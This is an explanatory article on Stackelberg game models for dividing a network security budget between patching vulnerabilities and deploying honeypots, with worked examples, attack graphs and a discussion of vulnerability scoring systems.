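# Dividing a Security Budget Between Patching and Honeypots: Stackelberg Game Models

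## The choice between patching and honeypots as a leader's move

A Stackelberg game is a mathematical model in which one player, the leader, commits to a course of action, and another, the follower, observes it and responds. Computer security researchers use these games to work out how a network's defender, as leader, should spend a limited budget when the attacker is the follower. The defender can spend it on patches, which repair known flaws in real machines, and on honeypots, which are fake machines or services meant for intruders to enter by mistake.

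In a hypothetical hospital, an administrator's small team has 80 hours a week for security work. A network scan has found 300 known flaws, a typical patch takes two hours to test and install, and about 40 new flaws appear each week. If the team only patches, the backlog stays at about 300. Time for honeypots would have to come out of the same 80 hours, because a believable one needs administrator time as well as hardware and software. According to *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2016), most of that time goes on managing the honeypot and analysing its data.

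The hospital is invented, but backlogs like this are common. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier (Help Net Security, 2026, *Verizon DBIR*). The credit-rating firm Moody's, using different data from February 2026, put the median time to patch such flaws at 87 days, and at 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by mid-November the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. It adds that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch, and that a run of outages at large organisations suggested that hurried patches were breaking things, so a patch can cause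 losses beyond the hours it takes to install.

### What each measure can and cannot do

A known vulnerability is an identified flaw that the defender can repair or leave open. A patch removes a known vulnerability from a host, meaning any machine on the network, and stops every attacker who relies on that flaw, however skilled or well informed. It does not fix other flaws, and it cannot help against a zero-day, a flaw that the attacker can use but the defender does not yet know about, because no patch for it exists. Patching is one kind of hardening, which covers any measure that makes real systems harder to attack. The distinction matters because several models that appear to be about patching instead include a firewall or some general "protection".

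A honeypot is a monitored fake host or service with no legitimate users. It does not fix any vulnerabilities in the real network. Its first benefit is detection. Any connection to it is suspicious, so it can raise an alarm without recognising the exploit and can catch an attacker who uses a zero-day. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) treats deception as a separate line of defence largely because controls such as intrusion detection cope poorly with new attacks.

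A honeypot also diverts effort, since an intruder who is breaking into a fake server has less time to attack real ones. Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012) point out in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* that recording the break-in may even reveal which hole to patch next. Enough honeypots can also produce deterrence, meaning that no attack has a positive expected payoff. Suppose a break-in is worth 100 to the attacker and getting caught costs 200. Even with an exploit that never fails, an attack has a negative expected payoff once more than a third of the machines that look alike are honeypots.

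A honeypot helps only if the attacker touches it or fears doing so. Attackers know that honeypots exist and probe for them. Píbil and colleagues distinguish cheap "low interaction" honeypots, which a simple probe exposes, from "high interaction" ones, for which the defender must simulate users and network traffic. Convincing honeypots are therefore scarce, and an attacker who avoids them faces the same unpatched network as before.

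### The defender's problem in symbols

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg devised the leader–follower model in 1934 for two competing firms, one of which moves first. In *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity*, Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues (2019) solve it by backward induction. The leader works out the follower's best response to each possible action, then chooses the action that leaves the leader best off given that response. In network defence, the follower's best response is the attack plan with the highest payoff for the attacker, given what the attacker knows of the defence.

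For a budget that covers both measures, let *x* list the patches (*x*ᵢ is 1 if the defender repairs vulnerability *i* and 0 if not) and let *y* list the honeypots (*y*ₜ is the number of fake hosts of type *t*). Each patch costs *c*ᵢ, each honeypot costs *h*ₜ, and the budget is *B*. Write *a* for an attack plan, *U* for the attacker's expected payoff and *L* for the defender's expected loss. The defender's problem is then:

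> Choose *x* and *y* to minimise *L*(*x*, *y*, *a*\*)
>
> subject to Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *h*ₜ*y*ₜ ≤ *B*,
>
> where *a*\* is the plan *a* that maximises *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*).

The last line makes this a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one of its constraints is another player's optimisation problem. Its solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes the best commitment it can, given that the follower plays a best response. *L* and *U* need not define a zero-sum game, since a ransomware gang may collect far less than the hospital loses, and the attacker has its own expenses.

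Published models differ in how they account for money. *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*, by Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, for instance, includes the cost of honeypots in the defender's loss and also caps their number. Under a fixed budget, the defender may as well spend everything, because leftover money has no value. When the cost counts as a loss, the defender stops adding honeypots once another would cost more than it saves.

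Two attack plans sometimes give the attacker the same payoff but harm the defender to very different degrees. The usual convention is that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) uses a small game to show why this seemingly optimistic convention is mostly harmless. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

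| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A pure commitment is a commitment to one definite action. If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower picks Right and the leader gets 2, whereas committing to Top brings only 1. A randomised commitment fixes the probability of each action. If the leader commits to a fair coin toss between the rows, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. Under the tie-breaking convention, the follower picks Right and the leader averages 2.5. A spiteful follower could choose Left and hold the leader to 0.5, but if the leader plays Top 49% of the time, the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader averages 2.49. The convention lets us give the leader's best payoff as 2.5 rather than "as close to 2.5 as you like".

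The leader does worse when both players move simultaneously. Top gives the leader more than Bottom in either column, so a follower who cannot see the leader's move expects Top and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, commitment never gives the leader less than a Nash equilibrium does, because the leader could commit to its strategy from that equilibrium.

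### Why the defender moves first

The defender has usually installed patches and honeypots before a given attacker arrives. The attacker then does reconnaissance before and between exploits and adapts to what it finds. This order of events is the main argument for modeling the defender as the leader. A second, practical argument is that, as Korzhyk and colleagues observe, the attacker in a Stackelberg game needs to know only the defender's strategy, while in a simultaneous game the attacker must also know the defender's payoffs, which is less plausible. The defender still has to estimate the attacker's payoffs.

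A honeypot is useless if the attacker can identify it, so the models let the attacker observe only more limited information, such as the number and types of honeypots or the probabilities with which the defender places them. Randomised commitments matter most for honeypots. In a case study based on a television company's network, Durkota and colleagues found that the defender did best by choosing one set of three honeypots with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25. Under the less likely set, one tempting real machine had no fake copy, but the attacker still left it alone because a lone machine of that kind was more likely than not to be a honeypot.

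The defender gains less from randomising patches than from randomising honeypots. If a scan shows which hosts the defender has patched, the attacker can respond to that information, and the probabilities used to choose those hosts no longer matter.

Some attackers skip surveillance, and simultaneous play may describe those cases better. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a broad class of games where guards cover targets, the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can safely use it. The result can fail when an attacker strikes several targets at once. An intruder who works through a network host by host does not obviously fit the single-target case, so the guarantee may not carry over to network defense.

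### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps the steps an attacker can take to get from an entry point to a target. Each step has preconditions, and usually a probability of success and a measure of the resources the attacker needs. Software such as MulVAL builds these graphs automatically from the output of vulnerability scanners, so they omit flaws that nobody has catalogued.

One of the graphs in the television-company paper covers a network of ten office PCs, a web server and a database. A route through it has three steps:

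1. An employee at one of the PCs visits a malicious website.
2. A known vulnerability in the PC's browser lets the attacker run code there, which opens a path to the database.
3. The attacker exploits a known vulnerability in the database and takes full control of it.

The attacker can also enter through a flaw in the web server, and can try to guess the database password instead of using the exploit. The exploit works with probability 0.4, and guessing works with probability 0.1.

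On such a graph, patching the browsers deletes step 2, and patching the database leaves the attacker with only the guessing. A honeypot leaves every step in place but lowers the attacker's odds of getting through. If the attacker picks at random among hosts that look the same, one fake PC among ten real ones catches 1 in 11 intruders who try a PC, and one fake database beside the single real one catches half of those who get that far. But a convincing copy of a valuable machine costs more. In the television company's case, a honeypot that imitated the main target cost 130 units, against 30 for an ordinary PC.

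### From airports to computer networks

Stackelberg security games became known through their use in physical security. The ARMOR system scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigned air marshals to US flights. Both used randomised commitments, so an adversary could watch them without learning the next day's schedule.

Honeypot games developed alongside them. The earliest treated all servers as equally valuable, and the defender could do no better than to place honeypots at random. In 2012 Píbil and colleagues gave servers different values and asked how valuable a honeypot should look. If the real servers are worth 4 and 3, a honeypot that looks worth 5 may seem too good to be true and send a wary attacker to the server worth 4. They modeled this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and solved it for a Nash equilibrium, which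 in finite two-player games of this kind gives the same answer as a Stackelberg equilibrium. They also cite older military research that comes closer to the administrator's question, because the defender pays for both fake targets and the protection of real ones from a single budget.

Attack-graph games followed in 2015, when Durkota and colleagues had the attacker plan many steps instead of choosing a single target. Later games use much larger networks. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Ngo, Guo and Nguyen (2023) place honeypots on Active Directory graphs with hundreds of thousands of nodes and connections. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and machines.

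Most of these models allocate either patching or honeypots, not both. The 2012 and 2015 games and the Active Directory model place only honeypots. So does *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), which adds several attackers of differing skill. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) compares rules for what to patch first while the attacker adapts, and does not include honeypots.

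The defender cannot choose the patching and honeypot budgets separately, because each measure changes the value of the other. In the database network, once the defender patches the browsers on all ten PCs, intruders come through the web server. A fake PC then catches nobody, and the money would have been better spent on a fake web server. A fake database covers both routes, which makes patching either entrance less urgent. Only a model with *x* and *y* in the same game can capture these effects. Few such models exist, and most of them use a stand-in for patching, such as a firewall, a protected target or a costlier attack step.

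## A twelve-host network solved by hand

In this invented example, twelve office machines run the same software and share one known vulnerability. Patching costs 1 unit each for six of them and 3 units each for the other six, because those run a service that the team must test and restart at night. A honeypot that looks like an unpatched machine costs 1 unit.

The attacker scans the network and sees which machines appear to have the vulnerability. It knows how many of these are honeypots but not which ones, so if it attacks, it picks one at random. It loses 1 unit by making any attack. It then gains 10 if the target is a real host, or loses a further 5 in exposed tools and lost access if the target is a honeypot. If it stays away, it gets 0.

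Most of these assumptions come from the 2015 game by Durkota and colleagues. In that game, the attacker is also equally likely to choose any host of a given type, pays for failed actions and can stop at any point, and the first contact with a honeypot ends the attack. This example adds the patches and their prices.

### The price of deterrence

Let *r* be the number of unpatched real hosts and *k* the number of honeypots. The attacker's expected payoff from an attack is:

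> *U* = 10 × *r*/(*r* + *k*) − 5 × *k*/(*r* + *k*) − 1 = (9*r* − 6*k*)/(*r* + *k*)

This is zero or less when *k* is at least *r*(10 − 1)/(5 + 1), or 1.5*r*. The defender therefore needs 1.5 honeypots for every unpatched host to deter the attacker, which lowers the attacker's chance of hitting a real host to 40%.

Each patch removes one host that needs this cover, so it saves 1.5 honeypots. The defender should patch a host only if the patch costs less than 1.5 honeypots, and only the six cheap patches do.

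| Plan | Spent on patches | Spent on honeypots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots only | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Six cheap patches, then honeypots | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Patch everything | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Adding a seventh patch to the 15-unit mix raises the total cost to 17 units. The patch costs 3 units and saves only one honeypot, because the remaining five hosts need 7.5 honeypots and the defender has to round up to 8.

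The same ratio appears in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's honeypot game, the attacker sees whether a machine looks busy or idle before deciding whether to attack. If all the real machines look the same, an attack breaks even when the number of honeypots per real machine equals the attacker's net gain from a real machine divided by its total loss on a honeypot. With the payoffs above, that is 9/6. If some real machines look busy and others idle, the defender needs a weighted average of the ratios for the two groups. The game has a fixed number of real machines and does not include patching.

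Xu and colleagues also let the defender benefit from an attack on a honeypot by learning about the attacker. The best number of honeypots can then lie just below the break-even point, so that attacks continue. In the twelve-host example, the defender gains nothing from such an attack and only wants to prevent it.

With nine honeypots and six unpatched hosts, the attacker is exactly indifferent, so the 15-unit plan relies on the tie-breaking convention. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, showed that the tiny adjustment that usually justifies this convention may not exist when a defender's resources come in fixed bundles. In one of their guard-and-target examples, the standard equilibrium gives the defender an expected payoff of −1/3, but small adjustments to that strategy can secure only about −2/3. A different strategy could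 secure about −1/2.

Honeypots also come in whole units, so the smallest possible adjustment is adding a tenth honeypot, which raises the cost of the mix to 16. Honeypots alone would then cost 19 and patching everything would still cost 24, so the ranking stays the same.

### Budgets too small to deter

With less than 15 units, the defender cannot deter the attack and instead tries to make it less likely to succeed. If every real host is equally valuable to the defender, this means minimising the chance of losing one, *r*/(*r* + *k*).

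The attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of honeypots (*k*) to unpatched hosts (*r*). Patching one host lets the defender give up *k*/*r* honeypots without changing that chance, so a patch is worth *k*/*r* honeypots. This value is 1.5 at the deterrence threshold, much lower with few honeypots, and zero with none. A defender who patches six hosts and buys no honeypots spends 6 units without reducing the attacker's chance, because the attacker picks one of the other six hosts and succeeds with certainty. Spending the same money on six honeypots would have cut that chance to 66.7%.

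When a patch and a honeypot cost the same, the next unit of budget should go to a patch only if *k* exceeds *r*. This rule is exact for very small amounts of money, but when the defender must buy whole patches and honeypots, the two are equally good at *k* = *r* − 1 and the patch is better from *k* = *r* onwards. If a host's patch costs as much as three honeypots, *k* must be about three times *r* before the patch is the better choice, and the defender deters the attacker long before that.

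The table compares the two extreme ways to spend each budget. The percentages are the chance of losing a real host.

| Budget | Honeypots only | Six cheap patches, rest on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| 11 | 52.2% | 54.5% |
| 12 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 48.0% | 46.2% |
| 14 | 46.2% | 42.9% |
| 15 | 44.4% | no attack |

Below 12 units the best plan has no patches, and above 12 it has all six cheap ones. Plans in between are never better than both extremes. Moving a unit from honeypots to cheap patches removes one honeypot and one real target from the pool, so the difference between the two counts stays the same. With 10 units, real targets outnumber honeypots by two however the defender splits the money between them. Those two extra targets help the attacker less in a pool of 22 machines than in a pool of 10, so the defender keeps the pool large by buying only honeypots.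 With 14 units, honeypots outnumber real targets by two, so the defender makes the pool small by buying all six cheap patches.

This makes piecemeal spending risky. Suppose the team gets its money one unit at a time, always buys whatever helps most at that point, and cannot get a refund on a honeypot. It buys eleven honeypots before a patch helps as much as another honeypot. After 14 units it has at best eleven honeypots and three patches, with a 45% chance of losing a host. If it had planned all 14 units together, that chance would have been 42.9%.

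A second jump comes at 15 units, where the loss falls from 42.9% to zero because the attacker stays away. An administrator would have no reason to expect this from the gradual improvement between 10 and 14 units.

So far the budget has been fixed. If spending instead counts as part of the defender's loss, as it does in the game by Durkota and colleagues, the best plan depends on how much a lost host costs the defender. Below 13 units, the defender does best to spend nothing. Between 13 and about 15.2, the best plan is to buy a single honeypot, and above 15.2 it is to buy the whole 15-unit mix. Here too the change is abrupt, and a slightly higher estimate of the damage can raise the best budget from 1 unit to 15.

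### An attacker who keeps going

In the 2015 game, the attacker has no reason to try a second host of the same type, because the reward comes from reaching that type of machine and another attempt only adds risk. An intruder who wants to encrypt or steal from as many machines as possible does have a reason to continue. If the intruder attacks the apparently vulnerable machines in random order until it touches a honeypot, it compromises *r*/(*k* + 1) real hosts on average. This is because the *k* honeypots divide the real hosts in that order into *k* + 1 groups of equal average size, and the intruder gets only the first group.

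Such an attacker takes 0.6 hosts on average against six unpatched hosts and nine honeypots. It has a 40% chance of taking at least one host and a 1 in 5,005 chance of taking all six. The advice for small budgets hardly changes. Honeypots alone still lose fewer hosts than the mix with 10 units (1.09 against 1.2) and more with 14 units (0.8 against 0.67). The switch comes at 11 units instead of 12.

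Deterrence also holds if the attacker can stop. Each success leaves one fewer real host among the same number of honeypots, so if the first attempt isn't worthwhile, the second won't be either. The average of 0.6 applies to attackers that don't make this calculation, such as a worm that spreads automatically.

*Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (Reti, Elzer et al., 2023) tested persistent attackers like this. The simulated network had three sensitive hosts and no patching, and a run ended when the attacker broke into a honeypot. One attacker picked a host at random, scanned it and worked through the available exploits before moving on. Two honeypots cut its chance of taking at least one sensitive host from 82% to 55%, and of taking all three from 41% to 5%.

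The random-line argument comes close to these results. With three sensitive hosts and two honeypots, it implies that the honeypots multiply the first chance by 0.6 and the second by 0.1. The simulated factors are 0.67 and 0.12. Honeypots are evidently much better at stopping an intruder who needs many machines than one who needs any single machine.

Both calculations assume that the defender acts on the first contact. This is a strong assumption when the intruder may be an employee, because honest staff sometimes touch a honeypot by mistake. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who waits for two or three contacts before accusing anyone, and who chooses the number of honeypots and the length of the monitoring period together. Waiting lowered total costs in some cases, but acting on the first contact could be better when an undetected insider did a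 lot of damage relative to the cost of a false accusation. In the twelve-host network, waiting for two contacts doubles the average number of hosts the persistent attacker takes against the 15-unit mix, from 0.6 to 1.2. The defender would need nineteen honeypots instead of nine to bring it back to 0.6.

### Honeypots that the attacker recognises

If the attacker who makes a single attempt can recognise and avoid 60% of the honeypots, only the other 40% can deceive it. The defender then needs 0.4*k* to be at least 1.5*r*, or 3.75 honeypots for each unpatched host. Each patch now replaces 3.75 honeypots, and even the expensive patches cost less than that. Patching six hosts and protecting the rest with honeypots takes 23 honeypots and costs 29 units, while patching everything still costs 24.

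Those 23 honeypots are enough only if the attacker recognises exactly 60% of them. If the attacker instead has an independent 60% chance of recognising each one, fewer than nine stay hidden about 39% of the time, and an attacker who knows the total can then work out that attacking is worthwhile. Patching everything avoids this risk. Which plan is cheaper depends on how often real intruders recognise honeypots, which has to be measured by experiment.

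Recognizing a honeypot takes the attacker some effort, and a defender can try to increase it. Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007), in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, worked out when testing is worth an attacker's time. In their example, a break-in takes 30 minutes, half of all machines are honeypots, and any perfectly accurate test that takes less than about 4.5 minutes is worth running. The same reasoning applies to the 15-unit mix. An attacker who tests machines until it finds a real one needs 16/7 tests on average, or about 2.3, and attacking the real host then yields a certain 9. A perfect test therefore defeats the deterrent if it costs less than about 3.9 units, nearly four times the cost of an attempt.

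Rowe and colleagues also proposed making real machines look like honeypots, so that attackers who avoid honeypots avoid them too. For a host that is expensive to patch, adding a few signs of a honeypot might be a cheap third option, though their analysis does not include patching or a budget.

A recognised honeypot is useless in the twelve-host network because the attacker can pick another machine, but it can still be useful where an attacker has to pass through particular machines. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) includes a "competent" attacker who detects every honeypot on the network and will not pass through one. The defender therefore places honeypots to cut off as many entry points as possible from the most privileged accounts. These honeypots block the attacker's routes, which makes them a closer substitute for patches,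 although the placement problem does not include patching.

### A zero-day on every host

Suppose instead that the attacker has a zero-day that works on all twelve real hosts, and that the honeypots convincingly imitate the software it exploits. A defender who has spent 24 units patching everything faces an attack with a payoff of 9, the same as a defender who has spent nothing.

The 15-unit mix also fails, because all twelve real hosts are targets again and nine honeypots are too few to deter the attacker. If the attacker chooses at random among the 21 machines, its expected payoff is (9 × 12 − 6 × 9)/21, or 2.57. Eighteen honeypots reduce the payoff to zero, so the honeypots-only plan deters both the attacker with a zero-day and the one who uses the known vulnerability. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) takes this approach in a game where the defender can place fake vulnerabilities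 along a network's connections but has no patches.

The figure of 2.57 may even make the mix look better than it is. If a scan shows which machines have the patch, and all nine honeypots pose as unpatched machines, then every patched machine must be real. An attacker with a zero-day can pick one of those and collect 9 without risk. The defender would need nine more honeypots that pose as patched machines to close that gap, for a total of 24 units. Patching then makes the zero-day harder to defend against, because it divides the real hosts into two groups that each need their own honeypots.

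Honeypots alone cost 3 units more than the mix, and the extra spending acts as insurance against zero-day attacks. In the more favourable case, where the attacker cannot tell patched machines from the rest, the mix loses a real host to a zero-day attack with probability 12/21. The extra spending is then worthwhile if the chance of facing such an attacker, multiplied by the cost of a lost host, is more than 5.25 units. For a defender who would lose 100 units from a break-in, this means a chance above about 5%.

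### Which inputs drive the answer

In practice, these inputs come from vulnerability scores, past incidents and the administrator's estimates, all of which can be far off. The table varies one input at a time and gives the approximate range over which patching the six cheap hosts and covering the rest with honeypots remains the cheapest deterrent.

| Input | Value in the example | Range |
|---|---|---|
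| Attacker's gain from a real host | 10 | 7 to 19 |
| Attacker's loss on a honeypot | 5 | 2 to 8 |
| Cost of an attempt | 1 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Chance that the exploit works on a real host | 100% | 70% to 100% |
| Price of a honeypot | 1 | 0.67 to 2 |
| Share of honeypots recognised | 0% | 0% to 50% |

Most of these inputs can be wrong by a third or more without changing which hosts to patch. The number of honeypots is much more sensitive to them. If the attacker gains 15 from a real host instead of 10, deterrence requires fourteen honeypots alongside the same six patches, and nine would not deter the attacker.

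Durkota and colleagues tested their honeypot-only game in a similar way, by giving the defender an inaccurate attack graph and measuring how much worse the defender did. Errors in the success probabilities of the attacker's actions hurt the defender most, and errors in the rewards hurt less. Errors in the action costs hardly mattered, even when they were as large as 95%.

The attacker's loss on a honeypot is probably the hardest of these inputs to estimate, because it varies from one attacker to another. A criminal group with a valuable unpublished exploit may lose far more than 5 units when a honeypot records the exploit. Someone who runs a widely available tool from a rented server may lose nothing beyond the attempt. Deterring that attacker would take nine honeypots for every unpatched host, and the defender would do better to patch all twelve.

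## Describing the network and pricing the two measures

In the twelve-host network, the attacker could reach every machine directly, and all the prices and payoffs were round numbers. On a real network, the defender has to gather these inputs, starting with a list of hosts and a record of which hosts can connect to which.

Goohs, Mier and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Attack Surface by Learning Adversarial Bag of Tricks*, set out the rest of the inventory as a grid with a row for each known vulnerability and a column for each host. A cell is 1 if a scanner such as Nessus or OpenVAS finds that vulnerability on that host. Each vulnerability also has a score for how dangerous it is, a fixed cost for preparing the patch, and a further cost for every host that receives it. A separate marker records whether an attacker can reach the host.

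MulVAL turns such an inventory into an attack graph by logical deduction. It starts from facts, for example that the web server accepts connections from the internet and runs a program with a flaw that lets outsiders run code. It then applies general rules, one of which is that an attacker who can reach a service with such a flaw can run code on its host. That conclusion may satisfy the conditions of another rule, and MulVAL continues until it can deduce nothing new. Each deduction becomes a step in the graph, so a single wrong firewall entry can add or remove an entire route.

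The graph shows which steps are possible, but the game also needs each step's probability of success, its cost to the attacker and the reward for completing it. Costs are changing quickly. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* cites a November 2026 report by OpenAI on an automated audit of the Linux kernel, in which developing a working exploit cost $359 in computing credits on average and the full workflow cost $1,279. Probabilities are harder to find, and modellers often take them from public scores that measure something other than the chance of success.

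### Severity, forecasts and evidence of exploitation

Three public sources describe known vulnerabilities, which have standard identifiers called CVEs. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Its base score combines exploitability (how an attacker gets access, how complex the attack is and whether it requires a login) with the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts whether anyone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.

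The KEV catalogue contained only 1,007 (0.41%) of the 244,134 vulnerabilities published between April 2021 and late October 2026. Half of those 1,007 took more than 15 days to be added, and a quarter took more than 117. EPSS's data partners see exploitation activity for about 2.5–3% of published vulnerabilities in a 30-day window. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but the gap is wide enough that a flaw's absence from KEV is weak evidence that it is safe. CISA now gives the list less weight. In June 2026 it replaced the directive that had set federal patching deadlines for listed flaws with one whose criteria also include whether a system faces the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control the exploit gives them.

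A CVSS score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do, so a flaw that is hard to exploit but devastating can score the same as one that is easy to exploit and fairly harmless. The score is not a probability, so a score of 10 doesn't mean that a flaw is certain to be exploited or that it is twice as likely to be exploited as one that scores 5.

EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a vulnerability, but an attack graph requires the probability that the exploit works if the attacker tries it. The game itself is supposed to work out which exploits the attacker tries. Suppose an exploit works 90% of the time but few attackers try it, so its EPSS score is 1%. A model that uses 1% as the success rate will treat that route as safe, and an attacker who finds the other routes closed will take it.

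### Turning scores into payoffs

Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* how to build a game from CVSS data. They model a military network with five flaws in computer systems and three in physical devices. The defender sets up decoys of both the systems and the devices, such as a fake server paired with a fake ground vehicle.

For version 2 of CVSS, they estimate the probability of a successful exploit by multiplying the scores for access, complexity and authentication and then doubling the result. This is the standard exploitability score divided by ten. The well-known Heartbleed flaw gets 0.999, because it is reachable over a network, simple to use and needs no login. The attacker's gain from a flaw is then:

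> *V* = *P* × (base score) − (1 − *P*) × (exploitability score)

Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, has *P* = 0.859, a base score of 9.3 and an exploitability score of 8.6, which give an attacker value of about 6.8. The defender's value uses the impact score as the loss from a successful exploit and adds a reward for a failed one. Sayed and colleagues then rescale the eight attacker values to run from 1 to 10, which raises Log4Shell's from 6.8 to 9.19, and the defender values to run from −10 to −1.

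These numbers depend heavily on the scoring version. The attacker's gain from a Microsoft SharePoint flaw drops from 6.79 under version 2 to 1 under version 3, the lowest on the list. The version 3 probabilities are also puzzling. The paper calculates them by multiplying four scores and reports 0.727 for Heartbleed and Log4Shell, but with the official weights that product cannot exceed 0.473.

The stretching also makes every attack profitable before costs, and it means that adding a ninth flaw could change the value of the other eight. The attacker must choose one of the eight attacks and cannot stay away. The model can rank flaws, but it cannot show how many honeypots would deter an attack.

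In the game, the defender chooses which flaw to imitate and the attacker chooses which to exploit. If the two match, the defender captures the attacker. With version 2 scores, the best randomised commitment gives the defender −52.1, against −60.25 for choosing uniformly at random and −58.0 for a greedy rule. To find the most valuable patch, Sayed and colleagues delete one attack at a time and solve the game again. With version 2, deleting the flaw they label Ripple20 helps most, raising the defender's result to −46.4. With version 3, deleting Log4Shell helps most, raising the result from −48.94 to −26.49. Deleting Ripple20 does almost as well, but deleting any of five other flaws makes no difference because the attacker has better options.

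### Why a ranked list is not enough

Many security teams patch the flaws with the highest scores without using a game model. Goohs and colleagues show when this is sensible. Their basic attacker tries flaws in proportion to their scores and does not react to patches, so it keeps wasting attempts on flaws the defender has already repaired. Against that attacker, the best plan removes as much total score as the budget allows.

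Serra, Jajodia and colleagues (2015), in *Pareto-optimal adversarial defense of enterprise systems*, argue that a real adversary will get in through less important vulnerabilities instead. Suppose one route to a database needs a single flaw that scores 9.8, and another needs two flaws that score 6.5 and 5.9. A team that patches everything above 7 closes the first route but leaves the second open. Serra and colleagues therefore put the flaws in a dependency graph and compute the set that an attacker would exploit to do the most damage. The defender then looks for a Pareto-optimal plan, meaning no other plan improves one objective without worsening another. The objectives include both the cost of patching and the organisation's productivity, because some protective changes stop people from working. The method does not include honeypots, but it handled graphs with 30,000 edges in acceptable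 time.

Testing a patching rule against past attacks does not solve this problem, because those attackers were responding to the old rule. The latest version of *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, from late 2026, measures how much this matters in a synthetic leader–follower game. Each instance has eight vulnerabilities and lasts eight periods. The defenders can repair 5% of all exposed copies per period, on top of a small amount of routine patching. The attacker sees their rule and decides which exploits are worth the cost of developing. Once the attacker uses an exploit, the flaw appears in a public catalogue after a delay, but only if a fix exists.

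The main comparison is between patching catalogued flaws first and patching in order of a published score. The researchers evaluated each rule against the attacks that an existing policy had provoked (the "replay") and against an attacker who responds to the new rule. Across 1,600 instances at an intermediate development cost, the catalogue rule was better in the replay by 3.0% of the loss under the existing policy, but the score rule was better by 4.7% once the attacker could respond. The catalogue rule leaves unlisted flaws open for longer, which makes more exploits worth developing, an average of 3.68 of the eight compared with 3.19 under the score rule.

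Ranking flaws only by their predicted probability of exploitation did 2.6% better than the score rule in the replay but 11.9% worse once attackers responded. The forecast reflected which flaws attackers preferred under the old policy, and the new rule changed those preferences. Multiplying the forecast by the score kept a gain of 1.1%.

The size of these effects depends on invented costs. The first reversal appeared at only 3 of the 21 cost levels tested and the second at 12. At low development costs, both evaluations favoured the score rule over the catalogue rule, and this result may matter more as exploits get cheaper. A reversal also requires attackers to notice the change. In the first comparison, the ranking changed once attackers believed that about 43% of organisations had adopted the new rule. A single hospital can therefore use past data to compare its own losses fairly safely when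 it faces criminals who attack thousands of organisations, but not when an attacker has studied its network.

### Encoding a patch and a honeypot

Once the graph has its numbers, the modeller has to decide what each measure changes in it. The common choices are not interchangeable.

| Measure | Change to the model | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Delete a step | The patch works and covers the host completely |
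| Patch | Lower a step's success probability | The attacker may still succeed and cannot tell in advance |
| Patch | Raise a step's cost | The attacker can get past the repair by spending more |
| Honeypot | Add fakes to a class of hosts | The attacker cannot tell the fakes from real hosts of that class |
| Honeypot | Block a path | The attacker stops at the honeypot or refuses to pass it |
| Honeypot | Add a fake target | The attacker believes the target's apparent value |

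Deleting a step is the natural way to model a patch on one host. Lowering a step's probability of success suits measures that work only some of the time, but it can mislead. Suppose the defender has patched eight of ten identical machines. An attacker who picks one blindly succeeds 20% of the time, but one who scans first will find an unpatched machine and succeed every time. Modeling a separate step for each host avoids this error.

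Goohs and colleagues describe patching as both raising the attacker's cost and reducing its chance of success. These two changes can lower the attacker's payoff by the same amount but affect the defender's loss differently. For example, a step that always works, costs 1 and brings a reward of 10 has a payoff of 9. Halving the success probability reduces the payoff to 4, and so does raising the cost to 6. The attack is still worthwhile in both cases, but halving the success probability also halves the defender's expected loss. Raising the cost reduces that loss only if it makes the attacker give up or go elsewhere.

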